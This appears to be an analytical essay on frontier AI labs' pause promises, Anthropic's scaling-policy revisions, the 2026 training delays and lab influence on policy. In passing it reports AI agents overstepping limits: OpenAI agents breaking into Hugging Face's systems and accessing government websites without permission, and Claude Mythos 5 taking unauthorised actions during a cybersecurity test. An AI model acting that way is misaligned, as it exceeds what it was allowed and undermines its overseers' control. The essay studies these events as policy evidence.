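The lead condition is better than the 2023 promise on the first of the six questions and worse on most of the others. The table describes the old promise as it stood from October 2024, after Anthropic's first major revision.

| Question | The old pause promise | The lead condition in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which premise does it test? | None; it tests whether a model's safeguards are adequate | That a rival would soon take Anthropic's place at the frontier if it paused |
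| What threshold? | Named capabilities, such as significant help with biological weapons | No competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model; no number of months |
| Who judges, on what evidence? | Anthropic, on its own tests, with some expert input from outside | Anthropic, on "clear evidence" of an unspecified kind |
| When is the review? | After a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | No date of its own, though a Risk Report is due every three to six months |
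| What follows? | Anthropic pauses until its safeguards are adequate | Anthropic delays until it can argue that risk is contained or loses its lead |
| Who may change it? | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

Anthropic has improved outside scrutiny of its judgments about its own models. If a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important evidence, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and since April 2026 it has also been able to request a review itself.

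A reviewer can criticise but can't order a delay, and one who sees only Anthropic's evidence can't tell how close its competitors are. The public sees even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible concern for a company that fears careless rivals, but the resulting secrecy stops outsiders from checking how the race is going.

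### Defenders and critics of the change

Defending the new policy when it came out, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead. This is a good argument against stopping permanently in a close race, but a weaker one against a short pause to fix a specific fault, which the old policy also covered. Anthropic might lose some customers during such a pause but keep its place at the frontier.

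Events in November 2026 partly support Karnofsky's argument that rigid promises distort a company's judgment about whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic publicly concluded from forecasts that it had met its most important threshold, when it could have waited for results. It might have found this much harder if the conclusion had automatically stopped its work. However, a company can easily be honest about crossing a threshold if little happens as a result.

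GovAI prefers honest limits to promises that a company won't keep. But it also notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a change to Anthropic's policy could affect other companies too. The new promises don't necessarily have the force of those laws. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so it might be able to break the promises in Appendix A without violating SB 53.

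In his review of the new policy, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing openly that it wouldn't keep the old promise, instead of waiting until the promise applied. But he still considered it a broken promise that people had relied on, and thought it would make later agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between labs and governments. Anthropic's defenders can cite its power to amend the policy and the footnote about less careful rivals. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's compliance with the text, but a weaker answer to an employee who joined because of the headline promise and never read the footnote.

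A commenter told Karnofsky that a promise its author can rewrite is no commitment, and the commenter has a strong case. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trust, but doesn't need the trust's consent. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so it can drop a promise without advance notice to the public.

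Anthropic has used this power often. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under its new security standard, it narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats didn't require such protection. That may be right, but the timing made the change look convenient.

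In July 2026 Anthropic revised the research threshold again, clarifying that AI would not meet it merely by keeping overall progress from slowing down, however much slower progress would have been without AI. This ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed it. But Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so it evidently wasn't trying to avoid that result at all costs. The history supports Anthropic's statement that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

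The commenter's objection is therefore slightly overstated. Anthropic has to publish each new version and record what changed, which gives critics something to quote and makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly. Such a promise can restrain a company when breaking it would save little money, but it offers much less protection when a pause would cost billions, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

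Critics could also read Appendix A as a complete list of the situations in which Anthropic would stop. Anthropic addressed this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, by saying it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Readers learn what the company intends, but Anthropic can't break a promise to consider something, and outsiders can't check whether it has done so.

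Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence of those intentions. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. Amodei presented the steps he announced that month as voluntary and did not say that Anthropic had a significant lead.

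## Offers to slow down together and the delays of 2026

A lab that won't promise to pause alone can still promise to slow down if its rivals do, or when the danger is near. Either promise fits the founding justification well, because a lab that builds dangerous AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a chance to slow down together. By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of all three labs had said something like this. Two of the labs had also delayed training, though the delays had little to do with the offers.

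### Google DeepMind's plan for the last stretch

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs it as part of Google, had such a plan early on. On the company's podcast in 2022, he said he had imagined that researchers would stop trying to improve performance as they got close to AGI. They would use the pause to study their systems in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what the systems could do, with help from the world's best scientists and mathematicians.

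The plan depended on having a lead, because a lab can take its time over the final steps only if nobody is about to overtake it. In early 2022 DeepMind could still hope to be in that position. ChatGPT came out that November, and Google hurried to catch up. Hassabis told *The Guardian* in 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer while researchers did more scientific work with it. By early 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, he and Amodei were both suggesting that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators' involvement.

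At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He said he had always dreamed that the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. In a session there with Amodei, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, he said he would prefer a slightly slower pace.

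His answer to Chang was clear, but it commits Google DeepMind to very little. She asked whether he would advocate a pause, not whether his company would join one, and Google's management might overrule him. Her question also assumed that every other big company was willing, including the Chinese ones, so his answer would not apply if even one refused.

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, demanding that Hassabis publicly commit the company to stop releasing frontier models if the other major labs did the same. Protesters have since made similar demands of other chief executives.

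The value of such a promise depends on what the labs want. Axios described their situation in the summer of 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise is useless because each lab would break it as soon as the others stopped. But if the chief executives would sincerely pause if everyone else did, the labs are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each lab prefers a joint pause and races only because it expects the others to. Public promises can then help a lot, as long as the labs can check on one another.

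The protesters' demand is therefore a test of sincerity, because a lab that really wants a joint pause gives up almost nothing by promising to join one. Refusing would be some evidence that the lab prefers to race, but not proof. Its lawyers might worry about competition law, or its managers might not trust any available way of checking compliance.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a mechanism that relies less on everyone volunteering. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted the United States to set up a standards body with which developers would share new models 30 days before launch. If major risks emerged, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown. He told Axios that the rules should cover all frontier-class models, whatever their country of origin (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

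This is much closer to a usable condition than the 2022 plan, because it provides an outside judge and a fixed time for the review. But the trigger is now the discovery of a major risk instead of closeness to AGI, and the review comes after a developer has trained the model, so a slowdown would begin when the dangerous system already existed. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced any training delay in 2026.

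### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July, two weeks after Hassabis made his proposal, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

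The open letter's signers worried about AI that automates AI research. They saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and thought the world might need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

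The signers did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary", but the signers didn't say what would make it necessary. They also didn't promise anything themselves. Amodei could have turned the request into an offer by adding that Anthropic would slow down once the tools existed and its rivals were using them.

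The request still matters for the founding justification because more than a thousand people who work on frontier AI asked for a way to slow everyone down, which would remove one of the main reasons for their employers' strategy. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the labs only use the race as an excuse, although asking for tools that don't exist yet requires no sacrifice.

That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the labs might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. In September he told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui adds that the rivals might find it hard to agree.

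### Amodei's September essay

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and said that the time to slow down had come. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and safety researchers would have had little use for the extra time.

Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in made him fear what a more capable group with similar faults could do.

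Amodei's implicit condition for slowing down is that models are capable enough to be worth studying but can't yet cause a catastrophe. The condition is sensible, since researchers probably learn more from a month of safety research on a 2026 model than they did from a month in 2023. But he published it only when he thought it was already met, so nobody could use it to predict what Anthropic would do. It also leaves out public deliberation, a use of extra time that never depended on how good the models were. Amodei writes in the same essay that more time for public deliberation would surely be good, and governments could have used that time in 2023 as well.

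His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. The table sorts them by whose agreement they need.

| Step | What would happen | Whose agreement it needs | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with access like an employee's check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Nobody else's; Anthropic committed to it immediately | None directly, but others could verify a promise to slow down |
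| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The industry's, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult | Slows the companies that take part |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance | Other governments' | Could slow every developer |

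The only step Anthropic could take alone wouldn't slow anything down, though that doesn't necessarily make it an evasion. In an assurance game, labs race because they can't trust one another to slow down, and inspectors inside each lab are a good way to build that trust. But in his outline of the plan, Amodei doesn't say how much Anthropic would slow down if its rivals agreed to do the same, or how many rivals would have to agree.

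Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because governments can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a lab has broken a promise can report it, but nobody has to act on the report. This objection is strong if evaluators are meant to regulate labs, but weaker if they are meant to help rivals check on each other, because a rival that learns of a broken promise can stop keeping its own.

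Karpf also doubts Amodei's motives, noting that he was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to similar timing in June, when Anthropic issued an earlier warning days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the sale.

### The delays, one by one

OpenAI slowed some of its work in August for two reasons, only one of which involved a condition it had published beforehand. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published in December 2023, includes a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets, given only a broad goal.

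In early August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework required this slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

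Here a published condition worked as intended. OpenAI had written the threshold before it had any model that might reach it, applied it on incomplete evidence and against its commercial interest, and told the public within a day. Three weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

The other reason was the July break-in. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down in general, but *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the break-in. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it raised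 its safety and security requirements.

Altman presented the August measures as keeping a promise. "We always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the promise has no threshold for action, so it is consistent with almost any delay, or with no delay at all.

According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that in one of them, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by a British government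 institute. The pause may well have been in effect on 14 August. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause voluntarily, but anyone who relied on the first would have been misled about what Anthropic was doing. Nolan links the pause to the incidents and mentions no published threshold.

In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It set this condition after the pause had begun, and only OpenAI could judge whether it was met.

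During the September pause, OpenAI also held back the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised concerns. The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

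Anthropic's November delay is the only one that did not follow an accident or an alarming test result. The company postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" that the next generation would require a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. If Anthropic is still not satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

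Alongside the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making later ones more capable (Amodei, quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

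The November delay was also a new decision. Anthropic set a new standard, found that it fell short and waited. Outsiders learned of the standard only after the delay had begun. Amodei doesn't say in that passage how the company will measure whether it has met the standard. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a set of models and need its computers for the later stages of training. Another replies that an insider would expose a fake pause that Amodei had announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

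### Published conditions and fresh decisions

| Delay | Length | What set it off | Did a condition published beforehand trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work on Astra without the new controls | Varied by project | Astra might have reached the Critical level | Yes |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | The July break-in | No |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's test results | Partly; OpenAI wrote the requirements for restarting during the delay |
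| Anthropic: unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July | No |
| OpenAI: most advanced models | No end date when announced | Agents accessed government websites | No |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A new internal standard | No |

Only one of the six delays clearly followed from a published condition, and that condition was a capability threshold, not an expiry condition. None followed from an offer to slow down if others did. The labs were evidently willing to slow down in 2026, but anyone who read their policies in June could have predicted very little of the slowdown.

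The labs still had reason to go beyond their written rules. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra, and Astra had no part in the July break-in, so the threshold that worked in August would not have prevented the incident that worried people most. Managers who could use their own judgment responded to something the framework did not cover. Drafters should probably name events as well as capabilities. A company could commit to pausing whenever one of its models gains access to an outside system without permission. Such a rule would have required at least three of the pauses in the table.

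Rivals also can't plan around decisions made case by case. Anthropic revealed its summer pause only afterwards, so no competitor could have matched it. If two labs each wait a few weeks at different times, each can catch up while the other waits, and the race may hardly slow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

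Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, is more willing to rely on judgment. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. That describes well what safety work requires, but somebody has to decide how much time is enough. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom expects market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company to influence that decision. He also thinks more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, the threat of resignations worked as an unwritten condition.

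Even the condition that worked did not last long in its original form. On 18 August, eleven days after announcing the Astra slowdown, OpenAI said it was revising the framework. The new version may well be stricter, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and OpenAI promised a broader approach. But a rival deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's conditions would notice how soon the company began to rewrite them.

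The delays also weaken the claim that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. Two competitors each did so more than once in five months, and neither dropped out of the leading group. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, since the price may have risen for other reasons, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

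RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, uses a rough calculation to defend the refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. The calculation is sound for a permanent stop that leaves the field to a less careful rival. It doesn't apply to a delay short enough for Anthropic to keep its place, and the experience of 2026 suggests that a lab can delay for at least several weeks without losing its place.

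### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group puts a delay into a model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, then calculates how much later AI reaches a given level of ability. The results vary widely. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

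The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic has delayed one training run and not its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep improving their methods and use the idle computing power for other experiments. The model they start training in January should therefore be better than the one they would have started in November. Three days is about 7 percent of six weeks, so on this estimate Anthropic makes up at least nine-tenths of the lost time.

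Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous AI will arrive. A company can lose weeks of its commercial lead without changing that date much. But Amodei's comparison probably also overstates the setback. If Anthropic's research continues, its lead in methods shrinks by less than six weeks, even if its next product comes out six weeks late.

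The 14-day wait should have a larger effect than the other concession, though it sounds smaller, provided that Anthropic keeps it up. It applies to every new model and interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

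Amodei has suggested that the whole industry should wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock put the total delay from a 60-day wait at 126 days, the figure in their title. The delays add up over successive models, but researchers keep working in the meantime with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. Their numbers and Lifland's come from the same model, so they are not independent evidence, and the model's inputs are very uncertain. But the delays come out so short because research continues in the meantime, and that would be true in almost any realistic model.

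Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He did not claim that the delay would postpone dangerous AI by six weeks. If Anthropic starts training in January with weights that a hostile government can't steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the model arrives only a few days late. Outsiders could judge this if Anthropic published the standard it set itself in the autumn and the embedded evaluators confirmed before training began that the company had met it.

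## Whether being at the frontier buys influence on policy

The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, and each lab could end its own delay. A law could slow every American lab for much longer. Influence on policy would therefore be a strong reason for having a careful lab, if a research institute couldn't get the same law passed.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a large part of Anthropic's stated strategy for years has been the premise that leading on AI earns a company a say in Washington. Supporters sometimes add that regulators take big companies more seriously than they take activists. On its website, Anthropic makes the milder claim that it has "a front-row seat" to a fast-improving technology, which describes its view of the technology rather than its influence on policy. In his November essay, Amodei lists careful advocacy for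 "appropriate societal guardrails" among the ways the company hoped to reduce risk. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have said how much influence would be enough, or when the company should have it by.

A frontier lab could influence policy because it knows things outsiders don't, because lawmakers can copy its practices, because it has money for lobbying, or because it can refuse to sell governments something they want. Knowledge is the most obvious source. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and then its head of policy, told Axios in September 2025 that the company was planning a major expansion in Washington to prepare lawmakers for the changes ahead (*Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, 2025). He said the speed of progress was the hardest thing to get across.

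Amodei wrote that Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, which had unusual hacking ability, proved "beyond doubt" that AI had become a tool of strategic consequence, and that many policymakers were becoming more open to acting. Only a developer could have provided this proof, but Anthropic did so by building the dangerous model. OpenAI's agents presumably also got lawmakers' attention when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody would say that the break-in justifies OpenAI's existence.

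### The state laws

In 2024 Anthropic lobbied to narrow SB 1047, a strict California safety bill, and gave the amended version lukewarm support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. When their draft report came out in March 2025, Anthropic welcomed it and pointed out that it already did much of what they recommended, such as publishing how it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

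That July, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* called for a law requiring developers to publish a safety framework like the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, so the law would have required little change from the leading labs. But Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful, which would be a real gain.

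SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is close to what Anthropic requested. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, but Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had added the publication rules within days of Anthropic's July proposal and just after the academics' final report. Encode and other campaign groups sponsored the bill. Neither the academics, who provided the rationale, nor the campaigners, who did much of the political work, had a frontier model.

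Anthropic's most distinctive contribution was probably to say that it could comply with the law, as a company that would have to. This was useful against opponents who said that regulation would cripple the industry, and an academic couldn't have said it with the same authority. But a developer a year behind the frontier could have, as long as the law covered it.

GovAI noted that lawmakers also built on safety policies like Anthropic's. But METR, which doesn't build frontier models, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic thanked METR when publishing the first one in 2023. METR still needed a developer to try the idea, so this is fairly good evidence that having a cooperative lab helps influence policy, and weaker evidence that it helps for the lab to be in the lead.

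Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* lists Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 among several events that led to public attacks on the company's credibility. He argues that its roles as a developer, a source of information about AI and a voice in policy debates increasingly conflict. An academic who gives the same warning as Anthropic is harder to dismiss because they have no product to sell.

New York's RAISE Act is a worse case for the premise. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Clark complained publicly that the bill was too broad and that its fines threatened smaller companies, although it covered only the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that cut the fines, removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. Anthropic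 and OpenAI welcomed the amended law. Clark's complaint may have made no difference, since other companies had also lobbied for a weaker law, but if it did, Anthropic used its influence to weaken a safety law.

### The Pentagon's two demands

Anthropic was already supplying the American military when it refused to change its terms. According to the appeals court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the second day.

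On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that under this ruling the Pentagon may drop Claude but may not order contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

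Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

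Unlike any research institute, Anthropic had a product the Pentagon wanted. But a supplier's refusal changes policy only if the buyer can't buy from someone else. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Almost a thousand of their employees urged them to hold firm, warning that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." If all three labs had kept the same two limits, the Pentagon might have had to accept them, but Anthropic couldn't bring that about by having a better model.

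The court's reasoning also poses a problem for the premise. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A careful lab is supposed to be valuable because it controls how its models behave, but the majority treated that control as a reason to keep Claude out.

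Groups without frontier models haven't changed Pentagon policy either. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2012, has helped win votes on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly but has not secured a treaty. Google's employees arguably achieved more in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, and the company let its contract expire. The protest didn't change the government's conduct, though. Anthropic at least turned two obscure contract terms into a national argument and won a ruling against retaliation that could help other suppliers.

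Like the Pentagon, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. In June the company published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei's accompanying essay appeared on 11 June, and the next day the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its two newest models. Officials had probably been preparing the order for longer than a day, so it may have had nothing to do with the essay. Even so, the order doesn't suggest that the government had much goodwill toward the company.

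### A seat at the table in September

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Amodei joined President Trump at the White House and signed the accord on superintelligence. Mascellino reports that the companies accepted controls and audits and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures.

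This is the best evidence that building AI gives a company access. Six companies signed, and no research institute or campaign group did. But Meta, xAI and Nvidia were there too, so a company didn't need a reputation for caution to get in, and the careful lab was only one of six signatories. Amodei also didn't get the limit on speed that he had called for earlier that month. The accord has since gained one deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

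People without a lab had asked for slower progress before Amodei did. On 3 September, more than a week before his essay, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to immediately negotiate a pacing framework and let third parties verify it. The statement came from the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, and followed the July letter from lab employees. The legislators had no more power than Amodei to make the labs comply.

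### The October draft and the November principles

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

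Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and automated AI research, but considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. He thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the government targeted it. This would plausibly explain why the company asked for a power to block models in June and made that power so hard to use in October. If he is right, the Pentagon dispute made Anthropic a worse advocate for safety.

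The critics included Encode, the legal research institute LawAI and AVERI, which works on AI auditing, none of which builds frontier models. After they objected, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In late November, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from liability. This wasn't a complete reversal, since in 2025 he had fought a plan to block state laws without any federal replacement. But in this episode outsiders seem to have influenced the lab more than it influenced Congress.

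In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three bills were before Congress or in draft by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. The table compares the bills with his principles.

| Amodei's principle | Who had proposed something similar | Closest provision in the bills |
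|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Anthropic for years; the FRONTIER Act in July | All three set up evaluations of advanced models |
| Testing and auditing | The FRONTIER Act in July; campaign groups in September | Independent organisations test models under FRONTIER and MONITOR, and the government does under SAFE |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei in September | SAFE places government evaluators inside companies |
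| A speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people | Lab employees asked in July for tools to slow automated research | SAFE lets a federal agency limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |
| Pacing the frontier | State legislators and Amodei in September | The same power in SAFE |

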